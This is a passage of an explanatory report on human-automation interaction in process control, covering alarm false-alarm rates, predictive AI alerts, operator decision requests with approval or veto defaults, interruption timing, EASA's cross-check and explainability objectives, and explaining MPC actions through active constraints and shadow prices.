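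Wickens and Colcombe tested how an alert's threshold affects pilots' performance. Student pilots steered a cursor while an imperfect alert helped them spot aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the alert caught 78% of the conflicts and gave a false alarm for 29% of the other aircraft. In the second, a lower threshold raised these figures to 91% and 47%. Pilots complied less with the second alert but steered better, presumably because they trusted that there was no conflict when it was silent and looked at the traffic display less often. They also spotted conflicts more accurately, and the researchers concluded that a fairly high false-alarm rate can be justified.

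That conclusion does not transfer easily to a control room. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment were on a collision course, so 72% of the second alert's warnings were still true. If a process upset occurred in only one of every 1,000 periods, an alert with the same hit and false-alarm rates would give about one true warning for every 500 it issued.

False alarms can also weaken reliance on a system's all-clear signals. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to decide whether a blurred grid of nine digits contained a 3. Before each image, a red cue indicated that there was a 3 and a green cue indicated that there was not. In two groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time. Participants in these groups relied on it when the red cue was right 95% of the time, but showed no reliance on it when the red cue was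 right only 75% of the time. In the other two groups, the green cue's reliability did not significantly affect how much participants followed the red cue.

The students would have scored better by obeying the cues, so their distrust was a mistake. They received feedback after every image, whereas an operator may never learn whether a warning was false. An operator also needs to keep some distrust when the model gives no warning, because the extra checking can reveal an upset that the model has missed.

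Operators who trust a reliable system tend to do less of that checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring this tendency, describes research in which people noticed more of an automatic system's failures when it failed more often. Even then, they did worse than people working without automation. In *The message matters*, an experiment on searching for rare cancers, participants missed more cancers when a computer aid had not flagged the image.

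The link between false alarms and behaviour is weaker than the theory suggests. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports a driving experiment in which participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. It also cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same when false-alarm rates changed.

### Is there a minimum reliability?

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon proposed a threshold in 2007. They pooled 35 comparisons from 16 studies and found that people aided by automation tended to do worse than people without it when the automation was right less than 70% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 12 studies and a measure of how large each effect was. They fitted the line

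d = 7.11·R − 4.64

where R is the share of all cases that the automation judges correctly and d is the benefit to performance, in standard deviations. The benefit reaches zero at R = 65%, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%.

Rein and colleagues advise caution about both figures. Only two of their 12 studies showed any harm from automation, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, the line would have no crossing point. They also found no reliable relationship between PPV and performance, so they could not set a minimum PPV.

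The biggest difficulty for process plants is how to count the periods when a system correctly gives no alarm. An air traffic warning system passed the 65% test when Rein and colleagues counted all the aircraft pairs it had rightly ignored, but failed when they counted none. The same choice matters for the reactor model with 1% false alarms. It is right in 99% of all periods, but in only 9% of cases if correctly quiet periods are left out. With 0.1% false alarms, the second figure rises to only 48%.

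Warnings with a low PPV can still help. In one of the visual search studies that Rein and colleagues include, only 23% of the warnings were true, yet participants did significantly better with them. Searching was their only task, so checking a false warning did little harm.

A warning aid's effect on performance depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as how often it is right. In flight simulations by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley, two aids were each right 60% of the time. The one that caught every event but gave many false alarms significantly harmed performance, while the one that gave no false alarms but missed 80% of events had no significant effect.

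### AI tools that predict alarms

On 19 March 2026 Honeywell (2026) launched Experion Operations Assistant. In pilot projects involving Chevron and TotalEnergies, it had made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms would have occurred. For the reactor heating at 1.5 °C a minute, this would extend the operator's time from 7 minutes to between 12 and 17. At 5 °C a minute, the ordinary alarm leaves the operator no time, and 5 minutes' notice would be just enough to respond. That assumes the fault shows some sign that early, and the average doesn't show how short the shortest warnings were.

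Neither Honeywell's announcement nor its product brochure, *Experion Operations Assistant*, gives a false-alarm rate or a miss rate. According to the brochure, an expert or senior operator approves the analysis and recommended actions before operators see them. This safeguard can catch bad advice, but a sound recommendation can still appear at the wrong moment.

The most specific results come from TotalEnergies' refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, where a Honeywell system predicted five pressure disturbances an average of 12 minutes ahead. Operators used the time to shed less important loads and keep a compressor running. Automation World's *Use of Predictive AI in the Oil & Gas Industry Offers Lessons* does not report how many disturbances the system missed or how many of its predictions were false alarms. Even if it missed none, its true detection rate could be as low as 55%, because a system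 with that rate would still catch five in a row one time in 20.

A pilot project would reveal the false-alarm rate much sooner. Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise* (2024) reports that Honeywell's pilots include 6 to 12 weeks of testing. Six weeks contain 6,048 ten-minute periods, which would produce about 60 false warnings at a rate of 1% and about 6 at 0.1%. Suppliers and their customers could therefore publish a useful figure after a single pilot. Honeywell leaves this figure out, and so does another supplier, ControlRooms. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* reports the company's claim that its AI detects anomalies before alarms while "cutting through false positives", but not how many false positives remain.

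### Studies of alarm prediction

In *APT*, Strem, Dhami and colleagues (2025) trained a model on six months of data from two waste incineration plants. The model uses 15 minutes of measurements and event records to predict whether an alarm will sound 5 minutes later. The researchers left out cases with another alarm in the preceding 20 minutes, because the operator would already know that something was wrong. Two of the researchers worked at ABB, which supported the study, so it is not fully independent of the industry.

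They score the predictions with F1, which combines PPV and the hit rate:

F1 = 2·PPV·H / (PPV + H)

The model scored about 69% at one plant and 86% to 87% at the other. In these tests, however, an alarm followed half of the samples. If PPV and hit rate were both 87%, the false-alarm rate on the other half would be 13%. Over the reactor's 10,000 periods, these rates would produce about 9 true warnings and 1,300 false ones.

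Alarms at these plants were much more common than the reactor's upsets, so a larger share of warnings would be true there. But the larger dataset contains nearly 17,000 alarms that came after a quiet spell, about 90 a day across the plant, and a separate prediction for each would nearly double those messages. *Multimodal transformer for early alarm prediction* tested a second model from the same group with the same 5-minute horizon and the same even balance of samples, so it does not establish the false-alarm rate either.

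*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a language-model agent that watches machines for signs of damage. The agent gave one false alarm and one redundant alarm in 20 tests, most of them on healthy signals. The researchers count this as a 5% false-alarm rate and expect more false alarms when healthy machines run for longer. One error in 20 is compatible with any true rate from about 0.1% to 25%, so these tests are too few to show whether the agent is usable.

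### Whether a prediction is an alarm

A prediction can meet the definition of an alarm if it requires a timely response. The clearest example is the fault that heats the reactor at 5 °C a minute, because the operator has to act before the temperature reaches 95 °C. If the ordinary alarm leaves enough time to respond, the prediction is better treated as an alert. Honeywell's display similarly places predicted events on a timeline of the next few hours.

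A predicted alarm also needs a defined response, and the operator cannot choose one without knowing what is about to fail. Strem and colleagues found the particular alarm much harder to predict, and their model's F1 score for identifying it was between 45% and 55%.

The right response depends on the PPV. In the earlier reactor example, cutting the feed loses 10 points and ignoring a real cooling failure loses 100, so cutting the feed is better than ignoring the warning only if the chance of a real failure exceeds 10%. At a PPV of 9%, the operator should check the cooling water first. At 49%, cutting the feed is the better choice if there is no time to check.

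Earlier warnings make this choice harder. TotalEnergies wants to extend its warning time from 12 minutes to between 15 and 25. But predictions further ahead are less certain, and a threat may disappear before it arrives, as *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes of warnings to drivers. In a plant, an AI controller may correct the problem without the operator. If the operator acts on a warning and no alarm follows, nobody can be sure whether the action worked or the warning was false. A plant can avoid this uncertainty by first running the predictor for some weeks without showing operators its warnings, then comparing the warnings with what happened.

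### Showing the uncertainty

A system could show a probability instead of a plain warning. In *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0*, Sudarshan and Seider train models to estimate the chance that a reactor will drift from its present state into an unsafe one. Real accidents are too rare to learn from, so they simulate them in stages. For the cooled reactor, they might start 100 simulations at 90 °C and find that 10 reach 100 °C before settling down. If they continue simulating from 100 °C and half of the runs reach 110 °C, the chance of going from 90 °C to 110 °C is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator. They also compare the number and efficiency of the alarms that different models produce, which they say earlier benchmarks left out.

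A monitoring system can also withhold alarms when its model's predictions are uncertain. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) compared this approach with a fixed threshold set for 1% false alarms. On a two-tank system, it greatly reduced false alarms in many cases. The approach failed for one fault because the neural network had learned a correlation that did not reflect how the tanks behave. Alarm rates also fell for faults that the signals should have revealed, so some of the reduction in false alarms may have come from making the system less sensitive to real faults.

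People do not always use the extra information. Wickens and Colcombe gave pilots an alert with a middle level for uncertain conflicts and found no overall benefit over a simple alert. In their first experiment, the alert with the middle level sped up responses when steering was easy and slowed them when it was hard. In *The message matters*, telling participants that a cancer was "likely" rather than "present" did not significantly change how many cancers they missed.

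A track record may be more useful to an operator than a word such as "likely". The display could show that 9 of the last 20 warnings of this kind came before a real upset, and which measurement to check. The plant would have to collect that record first, and for the reactor model with 0.1% false alarms, collecting 20 warnings would take about ten weeks.

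## Notifications that ask the operator for a decision

A *decision request* is a notification that prompts the operator to choose, approve or refuse something. A prediction of trouble leaves the operator to work out what to do, but an AI controller has usually worked out an action already and can propose it to the operator.

Engineers decide in advance how operators should respond to an alarm, for example by cutting the feed at 95 °C. A decision request leaves the response to the operator, either because the choice depends on facts the controller can't measure or because plant policy requires a person to make it. There is no reason to request a decision if operators would always make the same one.

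Many decision requests are not about problems. For example, a controller might ask whether to slow production tonight because electricity is expensive. Benchmarks for alarm rates do not count such requests, because they are not alarms. A controller that asked for approval every 15 minutes, as often as Yokkaichi's operators once adjusted their valves, would send 96 requests a day, which is two-thirds of EEMUA's limit for alarms.

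### What a request has to contain

In the earlier example, the reactor is at 95 °C and heating by 1.5 °C a minute, with an 80% chance that cooling has failed and a 20% chance that the temperature sensor is broken. The AI controller proposes to cut the feed. The engineers made this notification a decision request rather than a plain alarm because a technician sometimes works on the sensor, and the controller cannot detect this.

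| What the operator needs to know | In this case |
|---|---|
| The choice | Cut the feed or keep it running |
| The deadline | 7 minutes from now |
| The system's proposal | Cut the feed, because the cooling has probably failed (80%) |
| The consequence of each option | Cutting loses 10 hours of production. Keeping the feed running loses 100 hours if the cooling has failed and nothing if the sensor is broken |
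| What happens if nobody answers | The controller cuts the feed when the 7 minutes are up |

The deadline helps an operator with three other messages waiting decide which to handle first. It should mark the end of the allowable response time, not the shutdown itself. The stated consequences have to include what happens if the system is wrong, because they determine how sure the operator needs to be. In this example, an operator with mild doubts about the cooling failure should still accept.

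Showing a proposal saves time but can weaken the operator's check of it. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant, planned by researchers at the French grid operator RTE, that puts an operator's tasks in order of priority and shows recommendations only for those tasks. The paper lists anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information, among the biases that such an assistant has to allow for. An operator who reads "cooling failed" first may never look at the sensor. A display could show the two temperature readings above the proposal, although this would take the operator a few more seconds.

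### What happens if nobody answers

When the controller proposes an action, such as cutting the feed, it can either wait for the operator's approval or act unless the operator vetoes it. The two designs differ only when the operator doesn't respond, in which case the feed keeps running under approval but the controller cuts it under veto.

If the cooling has failed with probability p and the operator doesn't respond, the average loss is equivalent to 100·p hours of production under approval and 10 hours under veto. Waiting is therefore the worse default whenever p exceeds 10%.

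A change elsewhere in the plant can reverse this. Suppose the tank supplying the reactor is nearly full and a maintenance crew has blocked its overflow line. If the feed stops before somebody turns off the pump that fills the tank, flammable liquid will spill, a loss of 500 points. Suppose also that a second thermometer still reads 80 °C, so the chance of a real cooling failure is only 20%. Cutting the feed now would lose 510 points. Waiting would lose 600 if the cooling has failed, because the safety system would then cut the feed at 110 °C and cause the same spill, but the average loss from waiting is only 120.

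| Situation | Average cost of silence under approval | Average cost of silence under veto | Worse default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling failure 80% likely | 80 | 10 | Wait |
| Cooling failure 5% likely | 5 | 10 | Proceed, slightly |
| Failure 20% likely, supply tank about to overflow | 120 | 510 | Proceed, by far |

With the tank nearly full, waiting remains the better default until the chance of failure passes 85%. Waiting also gives the operator time to stop the pump. The controller has no information about the overflow line, so it can't choose the right default by itself. An operator who hears about the maintenance in the morning should be able to switch this request from veto to approval then, instead of having to veto the action later before a timer runs out.

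A veto is also useful only if the operator has time to check the cause, which takes about 5 minutes. At 1.5 °C a minute the operator has 7 minutes. At 2.5 °C a minute only 3 minutes remain, so the controller will cut the feed before the operator has finished checking. In practice, the controller is then acting automatically and only notifying the operator. Asking for approval doesn't solve the problem at that speed, because the deadline passes while the operator is still checking and the effect is the same as deciding to do nothing.

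An operator's silence alone doesn't show whether they agree, are busy, have left the room or are unsure. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) describes a case from steel plants in the 1970s, where supervisors could see little of what the new automatic control was doing. They often let faults escalate because they did not know how a manual change would interfere with the automation's own corrections. A system that acts unless the operator vetoes it would have counted this uncertain silence as consent.

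Dekker and Woods saw something similar when they gave four working air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher a scenario from a future system in which aircraft choose their own routes. One aircraft had lost its radio. The controllers considered taking charge of all incoming traffic, then only the nearest aircraft, then merely issuing a warning. They found a fault in each option and left the matter to the pilots, because early intervention was hard to justify and waiting left too little time to act. The exercise shows that experienced people can talk themselves out of intervening in a situation that worries them, but it can't show how often this happens, because it used static radar pictures, had no time limit and involved very few people.

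Under a veto, the operator also has to notice that a proposal is bad. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reviews flight simulator studies in which pilots who had delegated a task to automation often monitored it too poorly to detect problems. A third button, "I am checking", would help with part of this. The controller could cut the feed after 5 minutes if the operator has not responded at all, but wait until the seventh minute if the operator has pressed that button.

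### When to interrupt

A request with a good default can still arrive at a bad moment. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) distinguishes four ways to time an interruption. An *immediate* interruption makes the person stop and deal with it at once. A *negotiated* one notifies the person, who chooses when to open it. A *mediated* one goes through software that picks the moment, such as a break in the person's task. A *scheduled* one comes at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

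McFarlane compared the four methods in an experiment where matching tasks interrupted 36 people playing a computer game. Negotiation worked best overall, but immediate interruption was better where small delays in handling the interruption mattered. Each of the other methods also has a drawback. Negotiating takes effort, and people sometimes prefer a plain interruption. Software that chooses when to interrupt is one more thing to supervise.

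The allowable response time shows how much freedom there is in choosing when to interrupt the operator. At 95 °C, the reactor's operator has 2 minutes to spare, so the request can stay at the edge of the screen for that time while the operator finishes a step. At 98 °C, it should interrupt. A proposal to clean the cooler within nine days can wait for the shift handover.

The harm a badly timed interruption does depends on the task. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, 42 people worked through short sequences of steps. They took 639 milliseconds longer than usual to resume when interrupted before the third step, compared with 485 before the second and 515 before the fourth. The length of the interruption made no significant difference. In a chemical plant, a missed step is a larger danger than a half-second delay, but the evidence that interruptions cause more errors is mixed. *Examining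 the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* found that interruptions slowed people down in tasks of three or four steps but didn't cause more errors. Some earlier experiments with longer sequences, such as seven steps, found more errors.

McFarlane recounts an accident at Detroit in which an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew during their pre-flight checklist with new taxi instructions and a wind warning. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed. Plant start-up procedures also have many steps. A plant can reduce the risk of a similar error by holding non-urgent requests until the operator finishes a section, and by marking the step where the operator stopped.

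A postponed request also needs a rule for when to show it again. In the experiment in *Testing a Computational Model of Interruptions*, a simulated nurse whose question the participant had refused might ask again every 11 seconds. In a control room, a request repeated that often would be a nuisance alarm. It would be better to repeat it once, when the decision can no longer wait.

### A competition with an attention budget

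Engineers can set the timing of a few known requests by hand, but a controller that meets thousands of different situations needs a general rule for when to call on the operator. RTE and its partners tested such rules in a public competition in 2021. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Each entry was a software agent that ran a simulated power grid in five-minute steps through 24 week-long scenarios. About once a day, an opponent disconnected a power line for 2 to 8 hours. An overloaded line could trip and overload others, and the scenario ended in failure if any customer lost power.

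The agent made all the moves itself, but it could also warn an imaginary operator that it was about to fail, naming one of three areas of the grid. The operator's attention was modelled as a budget of at most 3 units. Each warning used 1 unit, and the agent could not send one with less than 1 unit left. The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, so it took 16 hours to recover the unit used by a warning. An agent that warned at every overload would soon be unable to warn of a real emergency.

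A warning counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. Later than that, an operator would have no time to study the problem, and the organisers considered anything earlier too unselective. The best moment was 35 minutes ahead. For a warning m minutes ahead, the score was

S = 100 · (1 − |35 − m| / 25) · F

where F is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. A warning 45 minutes ahead with the right area scores 60. An agent that failed without a valid warning scored −200, and one that avoided failure scored 100. The final score gave this warning score a weight of 30% and the cost of running the grid 70%.

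The winner scored 57.45 and the runner-up 47.63. Each kept the power on in 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave a valid warning before 5 of its 8 failures, and the runner-up before 4 of 8. Most of the failures without a valid warning came right after the opponent had cut an important line, when the agent had only about 10 minutes left.

The winning agent searched for sequences of up to four moves that would relieve an overload, simulated the best ones, and warned only if none worked. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, describes this alarm module as separate from the modules that choose the actions. The runner-up reacted more directly to overloads, with help from a model trained to estimate whether a warning was appropriate. It sent 0.78 warnings a day and was unable to warn 10% of the time, compared with 0.63 and 1.5% for the winner.

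The two agents' valid warnings seem to have rarely named the right area. The published scores fit the formula only if the fraction is squared, and on that reading just one of the nine warnings was right about the area. Guessing among three areas would have given three on average. The scoring also did little to discourage false warnings, since an agent that avoided failure got its full 100 points however often it had warned. The winner's rate works out at about 80 warnings over some 130 simulated days, almost none of them followed by a blackout. An operator who had to study each one would soon learn that the agent usually avoided a blackout despite the warning.

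The organisers' tests suggest that warnings get harder to time as the controller gets better. One simple rule gave a warning whenever a line was out and another was overloaded. Paired with an agent that did nothing, it gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios. With a capable agent it did so in only 10, because it used up its budget on warnings about problems that the agent then solved. An improved rule, which simulated the loss of further lines, raised the figures to 21 and 13. The state of the process alone isn't enough for an operator, or for rules like these, to judge whether a capable controller needs help.

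No people took part as operators. The budget assumes that attention recovers at a steady rate whatever else is happening in the control room, which is least true during a process upset. It is still useful as a design rule because it requires developers to decide how many interruptions a controller justifies.

### Timing a message word by word

The competition treated a warning as instantaneous. Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025), in *Timing the Message*, add the time that it takes to say a message, understand it and react. They measure time in spoken words of about 0.3 seconds each. If a message starts at time t, the listener has grasped the instruction after k words, and the reaction takes d more, then the listener acts at

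t + k + d

With the eight-word message "Shift right, car merging from the left side", the driver knows what to do after the first two words. If each word takes 0.3 seconds and the driver needs another 0.6 seconds to react, the driver starts to move after 1.2 seconds. If the instruction came at the end, the driver would start to move after 3 seconds.

Their system learns when to speak in four steps:

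1. It takes in the recent history of the situation, including what the person has been doing.
2. A small neural network decides whether to speak now and, if so, on what topic, how soon the instruction must be clear and how long the message may be.
3. The system looks up a matching sentence in a database. A language model wrote the sentences beforehand and estimated how much a listener would understand after each word.
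4. A simulated person reacts after the delay. The system receives a reward for the result, minus a cost for speaking, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network over many trials.

The trained system succeeded in 97% of attempts in a spacecraft-landing game and 93% in a motorway-merging simulation. A version that ignored all delays succeeded in 22% and 28%. Most of the gain came from allowing for the time it takes to speak, which alone raised success to 94% and 87%. Allowing for reaction time as well added 3 and 6 points, which is within the spread of the results.

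The system performed poorly when people reacted slowly. It succeeded in 96% of landings when the simulated pilot took two time steps to react, the average delay in its training. When the pilot took three steps, 0.3 seconds longer, it never succeeded. Even a version trained for exactly that delay succeeded only 11% of the time. The researchers used only simulated people and left tests with real people for later.

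A request that gives a reactor operator 7 minutes to decide will fail whenever a tired operator needs 8. Designers should therefore time requests for the slowest operator they expect on shift, not the average one. They can also put the action first, as in "Cut the feed? Cooling has probably failed", and decide how much more detail to include when they design the explanation.

### The cross-check in aviation

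Aviation has a long practice of asking a second person to confirm a decision, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to extend that practice to AI. Under objective HF-04 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, developers should design an AI system so that it can request a cross-check from the user when it takes a decision that procedures require somebody to validate.

EASA derives this from the "two man rule", under which a second person checks certain actions before they happen. The rule catches errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing. To meet HF-04, a developer should provide information in time and leave the user enough time to intervene, given how much there is to read and how critical the action is. The exchange should preserve the user's situation awareness. The system should also choose a suitable channel, such as the screen when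 the user is busy listening. A related objective, HF-05, covers proposals for a better strategy in complex situations and requires the system to act on a refusal.

Under HF-04, the user should have an opportunity to "double check or veto" a decision, but the objective does not specify what the system should do if the user does not respond. A developer could meet it with a system that proceeds by default or one that does not. Anyone applying the objective to a process plant would need to add a rule for this case. The concept paper is early, non-binding guidance. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August 2026, extends the framework to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human user present.

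An operator reviewing a controller's proposal may have less to check it against than a co-pilot, who can look out of the window or at another instrument. If the operator sees only the proposal and the reading from the controller's own temperature sensor, they can confirm that the proposal follows from the reading but can't discover that the reading is wrong. The cross-check is more useful if the request directs the operator to a measurement that the controller did not use.

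### When approval becomes a habit

A common objection to decision requests is that people who approve all day stop reading what they approve. If the controller that sends 96 requests a day makes sound proposals 99% of the time, its operators will see about one bad proposal a day. If 99.9% are sound, they will see one about every ten days, so operators get less practice at refusing as the controller improves. At either rate, approving everything without reading it is nearly always right, and it saves time that operators also need for alarms.

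In their plan for a grid assistant, Marot and colleagues divide thinking into a fast, intuitive process and a slow, deliberate one, which usually accepts the intuitive answer. This works well in familiar situations. Experts rely on intuition most, which makes them quick but liable to overlook unusual details. Marot and colleagues warn that persuasive recommendations could lead grid operators to rely too heavily on the assistant and gradually lose their expertise.

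The experimental evidence comes mostly from cockpits. In one simulator experiment, 30 pilots flew eight descents in which the automation needed their consent before it acted. Each descent contained a conflict, such as an air traffic clearance that the automation was about to carry out incorrectly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. Olson describes a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Olson also reports that pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the indications that would confirm their expectations, so they miss anything unexpected.

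These results show that asking people for consent does not guarantee that they check what they approve. They are weaker evidence that repeated requests cause the failures. Eight descents are too few to form a habit, and the pilots still missed conflicts because they were short of time or the display hid the problem. If a plant only cut its requests from 96 a day to 10, its operators might therefore still approve bad proposals. The plant would also need better displays and longer deadlines.

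Fewer requests would still help, because the operator could spend more time on each one. The controller could make small moves within fixed limits on its own and request a decision only for large moves, unfamiliar conditions and irreversible actions. An attention budget would enforce this. Urgent requests need to be exempt from the budget, because a controller that had used it up would otherwise have to act or wait without the operator.

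Another remedy is to have operators approve a request by entering a relevant reading instead of pressing "accept". The reactor's operator, for example, could enter the flow of cooling water from a separate meter. This takes longer than a click, but an operator who finds normal flow has reason to question the diagnosis of failed cooling. If the number is always the same, operators will learn to type it from memory, so the method suits rare requests better than routine ones.

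Dekker and Woods argue that automation should continuously show how hard it is working to keep the process on target, instead of giving no signal until a threshold is reached and then handing over a problem. An operator who has watched the cooling valve open from 51% to 100% already has an opinion when the system proposes cutting the feed. This approach adds one more display to watch, and Dekker and Woods did not test whether operators would watch it.

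Marot and colleagues recommend regular training and manual problem-solving, so that operators keep the skill to disagree with the AI's proposals. Simulator training could include some bad proposals, which would also measure how many the operators catch. Refusal rates from the live plant are harder to interpret, because a rate near zero could mean that the controller is excellent or that the crew is inattentive. Response times are more informative because they show when an operator approved a proposal too quickly to have checked it, for example in 2 seconds when the check takes 5 minutes.

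## What an explanation of a controller's action contains

An *explanation* is information for the operator about why the system recommends or takes an action. An operator needs one when deciding whether to approve a proposed feed cut, or whether to switch off a controller that has already cut the feed.

### Explanation and transparency

*Transparency* is the degree to which a display shows what an automatic system is doing, why, and what it will do next. It is a property of the display as a whole, unlike an explanation, which concerns a particular action. A screen that always shows the cooling valve's position beside the next position the controller plans for it is fairly transparent, even though the operator still has to work out the reason for each move.

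Engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses, which Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call "seeing-into" and "seeing-through". Operators can see into a system when its goals and workings are visible. They see through it when it works so smoothly that they don't notice it, which is what network designers usually mean by "transparent". A control loop that opens a valve as a cooler fouls, without alerting the operator, is transparent only in the second sense.

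Boeing chose the seeing-through approach for MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Pilots could not see when it was active, and their operations manual did not mention it. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots tried to counteract a system they had no way to identify.

Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that everything should be visible. Electronic stability control in cars works silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and a display of every automatic function's workings would almost certainly overload an operator. Hiding a function makes sense if nobody will ever need to intervene in it. Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would never need to intervene in MCAS. An AI controller with a stop button does not meet this condition, because the button is there in case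 operators need to intervene.

### EASA's concept paper

The concept paper in which EASA proposes the cross-check also includes objectives for explanations. In a paper for a regional aviation conference, EASA (2026) dates Issue 02 of the concept paper to March 2024 and Proposed Issue 03 to 3 June 2026. Issue 02 deals mainly with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and leaves reinforcement learning to Proposed Issue 03. Applying Issue 02 to a reinforcement learning controller like Yokogawa's FKDPP therefore goes beyond its scope.

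On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for detailed rules on trustworthy AI, separate from this non-binding guidance. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving toward requirements for each domain of aviation.

In Issue 02, EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how an AI application produces its results. The explanation is that information. EASA separates what end users need from what developers, certifiers and accident investigators need. Proposed Issue 03 keeps that separation, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal.

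EASA gives explanations for end users five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. The right level of abstraction depends on the reader's expertise and the right timing on how urgent the situation is. Three objectives cover the other attributes:

- **EXP-11** asks for explanations in a clear and unambiguous form. The user should perceive them correctly, understand them in the context of the task and be able to act on them. "CV-3 high limit active" would fail with many operators, and "the cooling valve is at its limit" would pass.
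- **EXP-12** asks for relevance. An explanation is relevant if the user can judge from it whether the decision or action is appropriate.
- **EXP-17** asks the developer to ensure that the explanation is valid. EASA suggests ways of meeting EXP-11 and EXP-12, but none for EXP-17.

EXP-12 has a different aim from much of the research on explaining controllers. In *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches*, Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024) want explanations to increase trust, so that operators stop disabling MPC they do not understand. Greater trust is good only when the controller is right. EASA points out that an explanation that reveals a malfunction will not increase the user's trust in the system, but under EXP-12 such an explanation is a success.

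### Six kinds of content

EASA's examples of relevant content are the system's goal, the assumptions and context of its training, its reasoning, the circumstances it took into account, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. Research on controllers adds more specific items, and the cooled reactor example shows how each is useful.

Suppose the reactor's AI controller now sets the feed as well as the cooling valve. At 10:00 the cooler has lost 20% of its heat transfer. The valve is 80% open, the water enters at 20 °C, and the reactor is at 80 °C. At noon another unit will start up and warm the cooling water to 24 °C. To hold the reactor's temperature at full feed, the valve would then have to open to 133%, which is impossible.

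The controller's settings limit the cooling valve to 90% to keep some cooling in reserve, and limit changes in feed to 2.5 percentage points an hour. After noon the plant can cool a feed of only about 95%, so the controller has to start reducing the feed now. The operator sees production falling although the temperature is on target and no alarm is active. The valve is even closing, because less feed gives off less heat.

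| Kind of content | What the operator could read |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make as much product as possible at 80 °C |
| Binding limit | The cooling valve must not open beyond 90% |
| Inputs that weighed most | The forecast water temperature, then the state of the cooler |
| Counterfactual | If the water stayed at 21 °C or below, the feed would stay at 100% |
| Predicted course | Valve at 61% just before noon and 90% afterwards, reactor at 80 °C throughout |
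| Confidence | The other unit is 80% likely to start at noon |

The goal alone explains very little, because it is the same for every move. An operator who knows the binding limit can see what could be changed. If the operator or an engineer raised the valve limit to 100%, the plant could run at 96.6% feed after noon instead of 95.1%, but it would have no cooling in reserve.

A *counterfactual* states what would have made the controller act differently. The operator can check this one by phoning the other unit to find out whether it is about to start. If the start-up has moved to the evening, the feed cut is premature. *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC* (Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) describes a similar difficulty, in which the operator of an upstream unit may not understand a move that MPC makes because of conditions downstream.

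The operator can also check the predicted course, but only later. At 11:00 the valve should be about 69% open. If it is 75% open, something in the cooler or the process differs from the controller's model, and the operator has an hour's notice that 95% feed may be too much.

A confidence figure is useful only when weighed against the consequences of a mistake. By noon, the gradual cut will have lost about three minutes' worth of full production. That loss is worth accepting if there is any real chance that the reactor would otherwise overheat, so an operator who reads "80% likely" has no reason to stop the cut. Knowing where the 80% comes from would help the operator more, because a start-up time from the other unit's shift log deserves more weight than one that a model inferred from past Mondays.

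### Finding the reason in an MPC calculation

A controller that uses MPC already calculates much of this content. Each solution has some *active constraints*, the limits that stop the controller from doing better. Each active constraint has a *shadow price*, the improvement in the objective if the limit were relaxed by one unit. The shadow price of a limit that isn't active is zero.

*Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) uses shadow prices to explain the controllers common in refineries. In these controllers, a linear program (LP) chooses the most profitable steady operating point within the limits, and model predictive control (MPC) then moves the plant towards it. A large controller handles tens to hundreds of variables, and one small disturbance can change which limits are active, and therefore the whole strategy. Plant staff often search through large tables to answer questions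 such as "why is the LP cutting feed rate?"

The method relies on counting variables. The controller has variables it can move, such as the valve and the feed, and variables it has to keep within limits, such as the temperature. Each variable held at its limit uses up one of the movable variables that are still free.

Before noon, the reactor's feed is normally at its maximum and the valve controls the temperature. Once the water has warmed, the valve is at its 90% limit, and only the feed can still control the temperature. An operator could therefore be shown the explanation "the feed is now controlling the temperature, because the valve is at its limit". This resembles how a single control loop works, which operators already know.

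With dozens of variables nobody can see such pairs by inspection, so the method calculates them. The shadow price of limit j is

λ_j = Σ c_i · (G⁻¹)_ij

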